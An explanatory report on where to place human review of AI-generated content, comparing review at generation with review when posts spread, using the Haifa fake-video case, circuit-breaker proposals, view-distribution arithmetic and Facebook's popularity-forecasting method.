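# Human review of AI outputs at the point of amplification instead of at generation

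## Where a human check can sit between generation and audience

AI systems produce text, images and video far faster than people can inspect them, and some of that output breaks the rules of the platforms that carry it. One safeguard is human review, which can happen at different points. In *review at generation*, a person checks each output as soon as the system makes it, before anyone else receives it. In *review at amplification*, a person checks an output only when it is about to reach a large audience or is quickly reaching one, for instance because a recommendation feed is promoting it. All other outputs get at most *machine screening*, in which a classifier or a language model automatically checks every output.

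The idea of reviewing at amplification comes from social media moderation, and most of the relevant measurements concern posts that people wrote. The inference that these measurements also apply to AI outputs is fairly safe for AI-made posts, which go through the same feeds and review queues, but much weaker for AI systems that act on the world themselves.

*Reach* is the number of people who see an output, while *views* include repeat viewings. A *violating view* is a view of an output that breaks the rules, and *prevalence* is the share of all views that are violating. The share of violating views a reviewer prevents can be very different from the share of violating posts they stop. Suppose ten posts break the rules, and nine of them get ten views each while the tenth gets 100,000. A reviewer who catches only the tenth, before it spreads, stops a tenth of the bad posts but prevents 99.9%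 of the violating views. Most of the case for reviewing at amplification rests on this arithmetic, which depends on views being a fair measure of harm.

### One video, from prompt to mass audience

On 15 June 2025, two days into the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a user in the Philippines posted a short video to a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source. The video showed wrecked buildings under text that began "Live now" and named the Israeli city of Haifa. It drew more than 700,000 views. Fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse identified a very similar TikTok video as false and AI-generated. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the moderation decisions of Facebook's owner, Meta, describes the case in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

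When a video generator produced the original clip, only the person who had requested it could see it. A reviewer at that point could have prevented every later view, but would have had the least information for judging the clip. Footage of ruined buildings is unremarkable in a film or a game, and this footage became a false news report largely because somebody presented it as live from Haifa on a supposed news page. Companies mostly use automatic measures at this stage. TikTok (2025), for example, adds watermarks and Content Credentials (machine-readable information about a file's origin) to AI content that people make with its own tools. These marks do not block the content, but as long as they remain, they help later checks recognise it.

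Posting is the platform's first chance to act. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), automated systems examine every upload before it appears. They remove clear violations and pass unclear cases to human moderators, who decide whether the video goes up. TikTok adds that over 96% of what its automated systems removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. That percentage covers only the violations the systems caught, not those they missed. LinkedIn also blocks content at this point, stopping hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day, according to an executive quoted in Fortune (2026).

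The first viewers can check a post next, by reporting it. Their reports give the platform new information, but only after someone has seen the post. Six users reported the Haifa video, and several commenters pointed out that AI had made it, but neither Meta's reviewers nor its outside fact-checkers looked at it.

Content usually needs *prominence* to reach a large audience, meaning placement that brings viewers, such as in a recommendation feed, a trending list or a search index. A human check at this point comes after the first viewers have seen the content but before nearly everyone else has. The platform can also leave a post up without promoting it, which is milder than removing it. TikTok has separate eligibility rules for its For You feed, and its systems may send videos with many views to human moderators.

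The *trigger* is the rule that sends an output to a human reviewer, and the *review delay* is the time from when the trigger fires to the reviewer's decision. If Facebook had sent the Haifa video to a reviewer at 10,000 views, about 690,000 views would still have been to come, minus those added during the review delay. Reviewers would also spend time on popular posts that break no rules. The amount of time depends on the *base rate*, the share of items sent to reviewers that do break the rules.

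Resharing is the hardest stage to undo. People copy a video, trim it and post it on other platforms. The Facebook video seems to have been such a copy, so even a perfect decision at TikTok about the original would not have affected it. Within a single platform, matching software can apply one decision to near-identical copies. Beyond that, a late check can only prevent further spread and perhaps label the copies that remain.

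Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) states that the company found no violation of its misinformation rules and left the video up. The Board overturned that decision, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the following March, long after the war had ended, that the video had eventually been labeled. An earlier review would have changed nothing if the reviewer had read the rules as Meta did. The position of a check limits how many views a correct decision can still prevent, but doesn't affect whether the decision is correct.

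### Several checks at once

TikTok's automated systems check every video at upload, and people review the unclear cases. People also review videos that become popular, and the feed has a stricter standard than the platform as a whole. Since automated systems already check everything, a platform like this has to decide where to use its limited number of human reviewers and how much to trust the automated checks elsewhere.

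Regulators have also asked for checks at more than one point. In 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, proposed that platforms have protocols for spikes in illegal content during a crisis, and warned that recommender systems can make rapid spread worse. The law firm Bates Wells says the same package would also have platforms keep illegal content out of users' suggested feeds, and that a separate strand covers tackling harms at source. Ofcom has since moved to put the crisis protocols into its codes of practice, according to SystemTek's *Ofcom is working to stop illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026).

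### The circuit breaker

The best-known version of review at amplification is the *circuit breaker*, a rule that slows or pauses the spread of a fast-growing item, usually until someone reviews it. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, developed the idea with Karen Kornbluh, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, which Goodman co-directs. The institute also credits her as the first legal scholar to propose that platforms add friction (deliberate small obstacles) to slow harmful falsehoods. Senator Chris Coons later asked witnesses about the circuit breaker proposal at a Senate hearing on social media algorithms.

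This kind of check is modelled on the trading halts used by stock exchanges. When prices fall at least 7% below the previous day's close, the New York Stock Exchange stops trading for 15 minutes so that investors can take in what is happening. New Public's *Stopping viral toxicity before it starts* recounts that American regulators made such halts mandatory after the crash of 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6%.

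In August 2020, Simpson and Conner turned the analogy into a recommendation in *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation*, a report for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Platforms would watch for trending coronavirus posts that resembled claims fact-checkers had already debunked, were popular in groups that tend to produce such claims, or came from authors with a record of publishing them. If such a post was spreading fast, platforms would temporarily stop promoting it in newsfeeds and trending topics and move it up the queue for review. Individuals could still post it and message it to each other. Simpson and Conner wanted the pause early because platforms often remove a post only after it has done its damage, and it is hard for corrections to reach as many viewers as the original. They acknowledged that the side effects were uncertain and called for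 research on the pause. They also worried that a generic "not yet fact-checked" warning might cast doubt on good posts.

*Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*, which Goodman wrote with Kornbluh the same month, proposed a breaker that trips on speed alone. The two took the 300 top-performing new posts from public Facebook pages in a 12-hour period, did the same for other days, and looked for the point where the biggest posts pulled away from the rest. That gave a trigger of 100,000 interactions in 12 hours, roughly the top 0.01% of posts from public pages. Anyone could still view a paused post, but people who tried to share it would be blocked and told it was under review. Facebook was by then piloting its own breaker.

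Goodman and Kornbluh conceded that their trigger would often be too high, and the Haifa video suggests they were right. It got a little over 700,000 views and probably would never have tripped the breaker, because about one view in seven would have had to produce an interaction, all within 12 hours.

Goodman and Kornbluh's pause also differs from a stock exchange's trading halt, which ends after a set time without anyone ruling on whether the price was right. Their pause lasts until a reviewer decides, so how well it works depends on the supply of reviewers.

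Slowing a post is appealing partly because it seems to restrict speech less than deleting it does. The post stays up, its author can still point people to it, and sharing resumes if the reviewer finds no violation. A trigger based only on how fast a post spreads also doesn't depend on what the post says. This matters a lot in American law, because courts tolerate rules on when, where and how people speak more readily than rules on what they say. The law review article *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* defends friction by classing it with the rules on when, where and how people speak.

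Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform regulation at Stanford, was less comfortable with the idea when New Public asked her. She said a legally required breaker would suppress possibly lawful speech "at a time when no one knows yet whether it is illegal." She had mostly heard the term used for numerical caps on virality, which she pointed out would hold back the next activist campaign or hit song along with the dangerous lies. Her objection has force because a pause comes before any judgement and so affects innocent posts too, whereas deletion, at least when a platform does it properly, follows a judgement about a particular post. How a breaker compares with deletion therefore depends on how many posts it catches and how long it holds them. Pausing one post in ten thousand for twenty minutes is a minor restriction, but a two-day pause on breaking news can amount to deletion.

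### What AI adds

These proposals date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and were written with human-made posts in mind. The volume of AI-made material has grown a great deal since. Some of the most useful figures come from Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, because it measured what people actually see. Users of its browser extension agreed to share scans of about a million posts they scrolled past on LinkedIn, Medium, X, Reddit and Substack between April and June 2026, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that about 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words were fully AI-written, compared with roughly one in ten of the longer posts on Reddit and Substack. *As social networks fill up with AI slop* quotes Pangram's average of 13.8% across all platforms and lengths. People who install an AI detector are not typical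 readers, and Pangram's chief executive thinks they avoid AI writing more than most, which would make the figures too low.

The share is lower on the wider web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of English-language webpages from July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, though Pew could find a publication date for only 10 to 15% of pages.

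TikTok's own labels give a rough idea of the growth in AI-generated video. The company had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, when users were uploading more than 100 million items a day, according to Fast Forward's *TikTok Lets You Filter Out Its Billion AI Videos*. By July 2026 the count had passed 3 billion (ChannelX, 2026), though some of that rise may reflect better labelling. Staff at Kapwing, a video-software company, opened new accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts and sorted the first 500 videos on each by hand. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* counted 294 as low-quality AI content on TikTok and 104 on YouTube Shorts. One account per service is too little evidence for an exact percentage, but it shows that feeds recommend such videos to people who have not yet followed anybody.

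The Pangram and Kapwing figures suggest that people do see AI content, so reviewers at the point of amplification will have to handle a good deal of it. If most of it went unread, a reach trigger would filter out nearly all of it and leave reviewers with roughly the workload they had before. None of the figures above measures a rate of harm, since most AI-made posts break no rule.

The argument for putting human review at amplification starts from how unevenly views are spread across posts. The OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025) records a case in which hundreds of accounts used AI tools to make anti-immigrant misinformation and sexualised content, some of it depicting minors, and drew 4.5 billion views in a month. Human reviewers could check a few hundred accounts, but not 100 million uploads a day. Reviewers are already scarce. In *Millions of Volunteers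 Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) describes volunteer moderators as overworked and short of support. She moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. Her team used to spend its time judging expertise, and now must also judge whether a human wrote the answer. On this view, an hour of review prevents far more harm on a post that a million people will see than on one that eleven people will see.

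The argument for checking at generation is that some content does all its harm to the first person who receives it. A fraudulent message written for one pensioner will never reach enough people to trigger a review. Even when harm grows with the audience, content can spread widely before anyone reviews it. Goodman cites a video promoting hydroxychloroquine as a Covid cure that reached 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours. Reach works even less well as a trigger for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending payments or changing files, because their actions can do damage without anyone viewing anything. The nearest counterpart to reach is the *scope of an action*, meaning how many people or systems, or how much money, it can affect. The matching human check is an *approval gate*, where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action.

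## The cost and coverage of checking everything or only what spreads

Suppose an AI system produces ten million outputs a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking everything takes about 83,000 hours of work a day, or about 10,400 people on eight-hour shifts, with more needed to cover weekends and holidays. Checking only the 1% of outputs with the largest audiences takes about 830 hours, or 104 people. The protection lost by checking fewer outputs depends on how unevenly views are distributed across them, which researchers have measured fairly well for online video.

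### What the hours mean in practice

The largest platforms could probably supply 83,000 hours of review a day. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, note that platforms like Meta and TikTok employ tens of thousands of reviewers, and that saving even 1% of their time could free thousands of hours a day. (Two of the four authors work at Meta.) That implies a total of hundreds of thousands of hours a day, which still isn't enough to review everything. At 30 seconds each, TikTok's 100 million daily uploads would take 833,000 hours, or about 104,000 people on shift every day. Reviewing only the 1% that spread most would take about 1,040 people.

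Half a minute is also optimistic for some kinds of content. In the viewing histories that 100 TikTok users donated for *SILC* (2026), a study of how apps deliver short videos, 75% of the videos ran for less than a minute. But *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) found that the average English-language YouTube video lasts 635 seconds, so watching one to the end takes 21 times as long as the example allows. The median is only about two minutes, but staffing depends on the average because long videos take up most of the hours. Reviewers can skip through a video or read a transcript, but they will miss things. They also need to understand the language, so a platform can't simply assign spare English-speaking reviewers to Hungarian videos.

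Checking every output of a large chatbot would take far more review time. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion user messages a day in mid-2025. OpenAI has not disclosed a newer daily figure, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's statistics page. At one reply per message and 30 seconds of review per reply, checking everything would take 20.8 million hours a day, or 2.6 million people working eight-hour shifts.

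Today's number is probably higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when it handled 2.5 billion messages a day, and had 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If the average user still sends as many messages, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day and full review would take 4.5 million people. That assumption is rough, because the average depends on the mix of new and old users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

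Reviewing 1% of the mid-2025 volume would still take 26,000 reviewers a day. But chatbot replies can't sensibly be selected by reach, because nearly every reply has exactly one reader. A reach trigger would send almost nothing to review until a user posted a reply publicly and it began to spread, usually on another company's platform. The rest of the calculation therefore covers outputs that people publish.

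### How much the top 1% buys

The Pareto law is the usual simple model for very uneven quantities, such as wealth. Applied to views, it assumes that every item gets at least m views and that the share of items with more than v views is (m/v)^α. The exponent α sets how quickly large audiences become rare. When α is 1.2, an audience ten times as large is about 16 times as rare. With a smaller α, the most-viewed items get a larger share of all views. α has to be above 1, since otherwise the average number of views is infinite and shares of the total are undefined.

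Now suppose reviewers check the fraction f of items that end up with the most views. The trigger t is the view count that exactly this fraction of items exceeds, so (m/t)^α = f, which gives

t = m × f^(−1/α).

Under a Pareto law, the items above any threshold t have an average of t × α/(α−1) views. With α = 1.2, that is six times the threshold. Putting m in place of t gives the average for all items, m × α/(α−1). The share of all views that goes to the top items is their fraction f multiplied by their average and divided by the overall average. The α/(α−1) terms cancel, leaving

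share of views = f × t/m = f^(1−1/α).

For α = 1.2 and f = 1%, this comes to about 46%.

Reviewers can't prevent all of those views, because the trigger fires only after an item has already had t of them. An item above the trigger ends up with α/(α−1) times t views on average. The views it had before the trigger are therefore a fraction (α−1)/α of these items' total, which is one sixth here, and the remaining fraction is 1/α, or five sixths. Even if a reviewer decides the instant the trigger fires, the most that review can prevent is

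preventable share = f^(1−1/α) / α,

or about 39% in the example.

If rule-breaking is equally common among popular and unpopular items, the same percentages apply to violating views. A platform that spent the same 830 hours reviewing a random 1% of outputs before release would prevent 1% of violating views, so each hour of review prevents 39 times as many violating views when the platform waits for items to gain an audience. The next table shows results for other amounts of review.

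| Outputs reviewed | Hours a day | Share of views they draw | Violating views preventable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1%, at the trigger | 83 | 32% | 26% |
| Top 1%, at the trigger | 833 | 46% | 39% |
| Top 10%, at the trigger | 8,333 | 68% | 57% |
| All, at generation | 83,333 | 100% | 100% |

Each extra hour of review prevents fewer violating views, because each additional item has a smaller audience. Expanding review from the top 1% of items to the top 10% takes another 7,500 hours a day and prevents another 18% of violating views. Reviewing everything takes another 75,000 hours a day and prevents the last 43%. A platform that can't tolerate missing that 43% has to check at generation, by machine if not by hand.

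The share of violating views that reviewing the top 1% could prevent depends heavily on the exponent α. It is about 60% with α = 1.1, 14% with α = 1.5, and 5% with α = 2, where the case for reviewing by reach looks weak. The distribution of real view counts is therefore worth checking.

### Measured view counts

Searches and recommendation feeds favour popular videos, so samples collected through them make the typical video look far more popular than it is. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman avoided this bias by searching YouTube for random beginnings of video identifiers, the 11-character strings in each video's address. They collected 246,381 public videos in 2023 and 2024, then used speech-recognition software to sort them by language. The median English video had 38 views and the average was 7,644. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that a video with 150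 views is at the 68th percentile of all YouTube videos.

*Shorter Is Different* (2024) gives similar figures for two Chinese services, Kuaishou, which specialises in short videos, and Bilibili, where videos tend to be longer. The table compares the measured shares of views with those calculated from the Pareto law.

| | Top 0.1% of videos | Top 1% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto law, α = 1.2 | 32% | 46% | 68% |
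| YouTube, English | 54% | 85% | 98% |
| YouTube, Spanish | 54% | 87% | 98% |
| YouTube, Hindi | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| YouTube, Russian | 59% | 86% | 98% |
| Kuaishou | 59% | – | – |
| Bilibili | 29% | – | – |

Bilibili is close to the model with α = 1.2. YouTube and Kuaishou are much more uneven, so reviewing by reach looks better there than in the worked example.

McGrady and colleagues also counted how many videos passed certain view counts, which is enough to estimate how many views reviewers could have prevented. Among English videos, 0.86% had more than 100,000 views, so the cut-off for the top 1% is slightly below that. If reviewers had checked each video in the top 1% when it reached the cut-off, at most 13% of all views would have come too early to prevent. This is because 1% of videos times 100,000 views averages 1,000 views per video across the sample, which is 13% of the actual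 average of 7,644. Subtracting 13% from 85% leaves at least 72% of views that reviewers could have prevented, nearly twice the model's 39%. For Hindi videos, the same calculation gives at least 84%.

A platform would more likely set the trigger at a round number of views than at a percentage. On English YouTube, a trigger of 10,000 views would send 3.67% of videos to reviewers. In the example with ten million outputs, this means about 3,060 hours of review a day, and it could prevent between 84% and 93% of violating views. (This is a range because shares are available only for the top 1% and the top 10% of videos.) A trigger of 100,000 views would cut the work to about 720 hours, less than 1% of the time needed to check everything, and could still prevent between 69% and 74% of violating views.

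The Pareto law describes YouTube poorly. If it held, the same exponent would fit at every level of popularity. In the English sample, the exponent implied by the counts is about 0.6 between 1,000 and 100,000 views and about 0.9 between 100,000 and a million. Both are below 1, where the coverage formula doesn't apply, and the exponent presumably rises above 1 only among the most-viewed videos. The formula still helps explain why a small fraction of items can matter so much, but a platform choosing a trigger should add up its own view counts instead.

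The exact YouTube percentages also call for some caution, because the top 0.1% of the English sample is only 34 videos. In an earlier random sample by the same research group, sixteen videos had more than half of all the views, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). One hit more or fewer would noticeably change such figures. They probably understate how concentrated views are, because a sample of this size from nearly 15 billion videos will usually miss the biggest hits. The samples also leave out videos YouTube had already removed, which presumably include some popular ones that broke the rules.

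Rougher evidence from TikTok points the same way. In *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2024) requested random videos through TikTok's official research interface and received 577,517. In each year from 2019 to 2023, a few videos had enormous view counts and most had very low ones. But over 55% of the videos dated from a Saturday, which they attributed to a fault in the interface, so the sample wasn't really random. The play counts in *SILC* followed a Pareto law, but those were videos that people had watched, so they were more popular than average.

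Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues (2025), in *Political supply on TikTok*, avoided the official interface by trying every plausible video identifier. They collected 3.6 billion American posts over a year and found attention extremely concentrated on a small group of producers. That finding doesn't give the share of views that the top 1% of videos receive, so nobody can use it to set a trigger for review. Zheng and colleagues quote a comparison suggesting that attention on X is "significantly more imbalanced" than on YouTube.

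Applying these numbers to AI-made posts is an inference, but a reach trigger should keep review manageable even if AI content surges, because the number of items that pass 10,000 views can never exceed total views divided by 10,000. If AI doubles the number of uploads while people watch no more than before, reviewing everything takes twice as many hours, but the maximum number of items that can reach the trigger stays the same. Human attention therefore limits the workload, provided the platform can keep fake views out of the count.

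### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that rule-breaking is unrelated to popularity, which can't be exactly right. Guinaudeau and Rutherford's team found that political posts made up 1% of posts on TikTok but 3% of viewing. Rule-breaking posts might also get more than their share of viewing if outrage attracts viewers, or less if their makers stick to small groups to avoid notice.

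The Pareto model can handle both cases. If rule-breaking items follow the same law as the rest but get c times as many views, the preventable share changes by a factor of c^(α−1). With α = 1.2, tripling their views raises the preventable share from 39% to 48%, while cutting their views to a third lowers it to 31%. The rate of rule-breaking among popular items changes much more, by a factor of c^α. If 1% of all items break the rules, reviewers find 3.7% among the popular ones when rule-breaking items get three times as many views, and about 0.27% when they get a third as many. At 0.27%, a reviewer would look at about 370 acceptable items for each one that has to come down.

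The remaining assumptions are easier to adjust for. If a reviewer recognises only 80% of violations, the 39% falls to 31%, and any views that arrive during the review delay reduce it further. This kind of adjustment doesn't work for harm that doesn't grow with views, such as fraud aimed at one person.

### Adding a cheap machine check

Machine screening can cover every output for far less than human review. The following prices are round assumptions to show the scale. Suppose a reviewer's hour costs $12 including overheads. A 30-second check then costs ten cents, so checking all ten million outputs costs $1 million a day, and checking the top 1% costs $10,000. Suppose also that a company charges 20 cents for a language model to read a million tokens (word fragments), and that one output together with the rules comes to 500 tokens. One machine check then costs a hundredth of a cent, and screening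 everything costs $1,000 a day.

Screening everything by machine is cheaper than human review of the top 1% as long as one machine check costs less than a hundredth of a human check. In this example it costs a thousandth, so the ratio could rise almost tenfold without changing which option is cheaper. Long videos and larger models could raise the cost of a machine check above the threshold, and then a platform might run the expensive model only on items that a cheaper one flags. For short text, machine screening will usually be much cheaper than human review.

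Machine screening therefore reduces how much each hour of human review achieves. Suppose the screening correctly removes 80% of violations before anyone sees them, and the ones it misses are as popular as the rest. That leaves 20% of the original violating views to prevent. Under the Pareto model, human review of the top 1% still prevents 39% of the remaining violating views, but that is only 8% of the original total. The review still takes 830 hours, so each hour prevents a fifth as many violating views as it would without screening. Reviewers also find fewer violations. If one output in 100 broke the rules before screening, only about one in 500 does afterwards.

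A platform could also have a model choose which outputs people review. Take the same ten million outputs, of which 100,000 break the rules, and suppose the model flags 100,000, half of them correctly. Checking the flagged outputs before release takes the same 830 hours as checking the top 1%. It stops 50,000 violations and, assuming these are as popular as other violations, prevents half of all violating views. That is more than the 39% from the Pareto model but less than the 72% or more from English YouTube. The better use of the hours therefore depends on how accurate the flagging model is and how unevenly views are distributed, both of which a platform can measure.

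Reviewing both the flagged outputs before release and the popular ones at the trigger would take at most about 1,670 hours, 2% of the time needed to check everything. Together, the two reviews would prevent about 69% of violating views under the Pareto model and at least 86% with YouTube's view counts. They could prevent an even larger share if people who want a mass audience test their posts on the classifier until one gets through, because the violations it misses would then be more popular than average and more of their views would come after the trigger.

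## How a system decides that an output has spread far enough to review

The YouTube figures above come from view counts that researchers collected after the videos had spread. A platform has to choose what to review before it knows how far a post will spread. It can count the views so far, measure how fast they arrive, forecast the total, wait until a post is about to be shown in a prominent place, or go by the author's follower count.

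### Five triggers and their typical mistakes

A view-count trigger sends an output to review when its total views pass a fixed number, such as 10,000. It is simple to run, but it can't prevent the first 10,000 views, and an output that stops at 9,000 never gets a review, whatever it contains.

A speed trigger counts views, shares or other interactions over a recent period, such as the last hour, and fires when they exceed a set rate. Goodman and Kornbluh's threshold of 100,000 interactions in 12 hours is an example. A speed trigger reacts sooner to a post that spreads quickly, but misses posts that build a large audience slowly. It also sends reviewers some posts that get a short burst of interest and would have stopped spreading anyway.

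With a forecast trigger, the system predicts how many views a post will get and sends it for review if the prediction is high enough. The post may have hardly any views at that point. The forecasts are wrong in both directions, so reviewers get posts that never spread, while posts that spread unexpectedly go unreviewed until their forecasts rise high enough.

A prominence trigger fires when a post is about to enter a recommendation feed, a trending list or a search index. The platform controls entry, so it can keep the post out until a reviewer decides. The trigger misses posts that spread by other routes, such as links in group chats. It also needs a clear point of entry. If a feed shows every new post to a few hundred people as a test, the platform has to decide how many views count as entry, so the trigger again depends on a view count.

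A follower trigger sends every post from accounts above a certain number of followers to review, and it can do this before anyone has seen the post. It works best where people mostly see posts from accounts they follow. In a feed full of videos from accounts the user doesn't follow, it misses posts from little-known accounts that suddenly become popular, and reviewers spend much of their time on unremarkable posts from large accounts.

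### Two posts with the same final audience

Suppose two posts each end up with 300,000 views. The fast one comes from an account with 900 followers, and nearly all its views come from the recommendation feed, at first about 50,000 an hour. The slow one comes from an account with 150,000 followers and spreads mainly through links in group chats, at first about 420 views an hour. Both follow the curve

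views after time t = 300,000 × (1 − e^(−t/T)),

where T is the post's timescale, the time it takes to collect 63% of its views. T is six hours for the fast post and 30 days for the slow one. Suppose also that the review delay is always two hours.

A trigger of 10,000 views fires after 12 minutes for the fast post and after about 24 hours for the slow one. A trigger of 5,000 views within an hour fires after six minutes for the fast post but never for the slow one.

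Suppose a system forecasts each post's total views five minutes after posting and sends the post to review if the forecast exceeds 100,000. Early in a post's life, the expected total is roughly the current rate of views multiplied by T. That gives 300,000 for both posts, so a system with the correct values of T would send both to review at once. But five minutes of views provide very little information about T. If the system uses one day as T for every post, it forecasts 1.2 million views for the fast post, which is four times the expected total but still leads to a review. It forecasts only 10,000 for the slow post. That forecast rises as views accumulate and passes 100,000 after 11 days.

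| Trigger | Fast post: views before a decision | Slow post: views before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 views | 92,000 | 11,000 |
| 5,000 views within an hour | 89,000 | No review |
| Forecast above 100,000, correct T | 88,000 | 900 |
| Forecast above 100,000, T assumed to be one day | 88,000 | 94,000 |
| Entry to the feed, with the post held until review | Under 1,000 | No review |
| Author with over 100,000 followers | No review | 800 |

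For the fast post, the choice between counting views, measuring speed and making a forecast matters little, because most of the views before the decision arrive during the two-hour delay. Cutting the delay to 15 minutes would reduce the 92,000 views under the view-count trigger to about 22,000, a far larger reduction than any forecast offers. For the slow post, the delay has almost no effect, and the number of views before the decision depends almost entirely on the trigger. A platform can run several triggers at once to catch both kinds of post, but this leads to more reviews.

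### Forecasting views at Facebook

*Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of a forecasting method built for this purpose. Four of the five authors worked at Meta, and they first circulated the method in 2020. They wanted a forecast that a platform could request at any moment, for any period ahead, without much computation.

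The method starts from a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Here the events are views. Someone who sees a post may share it, which brings more views, and this effect fades with time. If it fades exponentially, the expected number of further views depends on just two quantities, the current rate of views λ and a number α that describes how quickly growth dies away:

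expected further views over the next period δ = (λ/α) × (1 − e^(−αδ)).

The timescale T in the example is 1/α. In the model, α = β(1 − ρ), where β is how quickly people respond to what they see and ρ is the average number of further views that each view directly sets off. Growth ends only if ρ is below 1. When ρ is 0.9, a post keeps growing for ten times as long as it would if ρ were 0.

In practice, the system doesn't have to estimate λ, β and ρ separately for each post. It uses two machine-learning models, both made of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each of many small trees corrects the errors of those before it. One model predicts how many more views the post will get over a fixed reference period, such as a day. The other predicts α. To get a forecast for a different period δ, the system multiplies the reference forecast by

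(1 − e^(−αδ)) / (1 − e^(−αδ*)),

where δ* is the reference period. If the first model predicts 20,000 more views over the next day and α is 1 per day, the forecast is about 7,000 for the next six hours and 31,600 for the next week.

To train the second model, the team needed a value of α for each past post. They could calculate it by averaging the post's age at each view and taking the reciprocal. A post whose average view came two days after publication has an α of 0.5 per day.

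Both models use 1,889 pieces of information, or features. The next table groups them and gives their importance, which measures how much worse the forecasts get when that information is scrambled.

| Information | Features | Importance for views over the reference period | Importance for α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the post | 282 | 53% | 26% |
| Views of the page's other posts | 484 | 9% | 32% |
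| The page itself, such as its number of followers | 349 | 16% | 32% |
| Shares, comments and reactions | 736 | 4% | 0.5% |
| The post's content, such as its language and type of media | 23 | 1% | 2% |
| Other, including the post's age and combinations of features | 15 | 17% | 8% |

A post's early views best predict its near-term popularity, while the page's history better predicts how long growth will last. This suggests that forecasts would be less reliable for new accounts, including those set up to publish AI-made posts, though Haimovich and colleagues did not test that. Their content features are also very basic and don't capture what a post claims or shows. The forecast therefore estimates only the likely audience, and the platform needs a separate estimate of whether the post breaks the rules.

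Many of the features are running counts, such as views per minute over the last 15 minutes or comments in the last hour. The platform can therefore update the forecast at any time by looking up the latest counts and running both models again. This takes the same time for a post with ten views as for one with ten million. The team also adapted an older method, SEISMIC, for comparison. That version has to go back through every recorded event, and its computing time varied by a factor of 4,000 between small and large posts.

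### How accurate the forecasts are

The team tested forecasts of final view counts on 100,000 public Facebook posts from October 2020, all by pages such as those of companies and celebrities. The median error was 56.5%, compared with 69.8% for SEISMIC. Forecasts made within a day of posting had a median error of 45%.

If an error of this size also applies to posts that will end with 100,000 views, half of them will get forecasts below about 44,000 or above about 156,000. To catch most posts that will reach 100,000 views early, a platform with a fixed trigger has to set it well below that number and accept many unnecessary reviews.

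The method was much better at ranking posts by popularity. Its rank correlation was 0.82, which on Kendall's measure means it put the more popular post first in about 91% of pairs. Forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding which post to review first than for predicting whether a post will pass a particular number.

Neither result shows how well the method works on rule-breaking posts, because moderators had reviewed all 100,000 test posts and found no violations. The team chose posts without violations because when a platform removes a post, it cuts short the growth that the forecast is meant to predict, and nobody can observe the final count. The test also left out posts by private individuals.

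The median post took about three days to collect 95% of its views. Under the exponential model, this implies a timescale of one day, so the one-day assumption in the earlier example was reasonable for a typical post on a Facebook page. A review three days after publication can prevent at most about 5% of such a post's views.

In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how far Twitter posts would spread from their content and the author's past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. They argued that even unlimited data would leave a good deal unexplained, since much depends on chance events after publication.

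Forecasts of how far something will spread improve once it has begun to spread. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), Cheng, Adamic and colleagues predicted whether each photo being reshared on Facebook would double its current number of reshares. They were right nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and their accuracy rose as they observed more reshares.

Haimovich and colleagues show how a platform could answer the same question with their model, by predicting that a post will at least double its views if λ/α, the expected number of views still to come, is at least the number it already has. They add a safety margin for chance, which shrinks as views accumulate but grows with the variation in how many people each viewer can reach. That variation can be very large on a social network, where one celebrity's share may matter more than thousands of shares by ordinary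 users. The paper gives no accuracy figures for this rule.

The evidence favours a modest use of forecasting. Before publication, a platform can only roughly guess the size of a post's audience. After the first few minutes or hours, it can rank posts by likely reach fairly well, but a plain view count is still worth keeping to catch posts the forecast misses.

### What the large platforms disclose

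Meta ranks content for its reviewers mainly by how severe the potential harm is, how quickly people are sharing the content, and how likely it is to break the rules (Meta, 2024). The company introduced this ranking because reviewers had been spending most of their time on user reports, many of them about minor or clearly acceptable posts. Meta doesn't publish a view count at which a person will check a post.

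Meta's "virality" measures speed and is only one part of a priority score. Such a score can bring a severe threat with a tiny audience to a reviewer, which a view count can't do. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will review a popular post, since other posts may always be more urgent. For instance, no reviewer looked at the Haifa video, although a rule requiring human review of everything above 100,000 views would have sent it to one.

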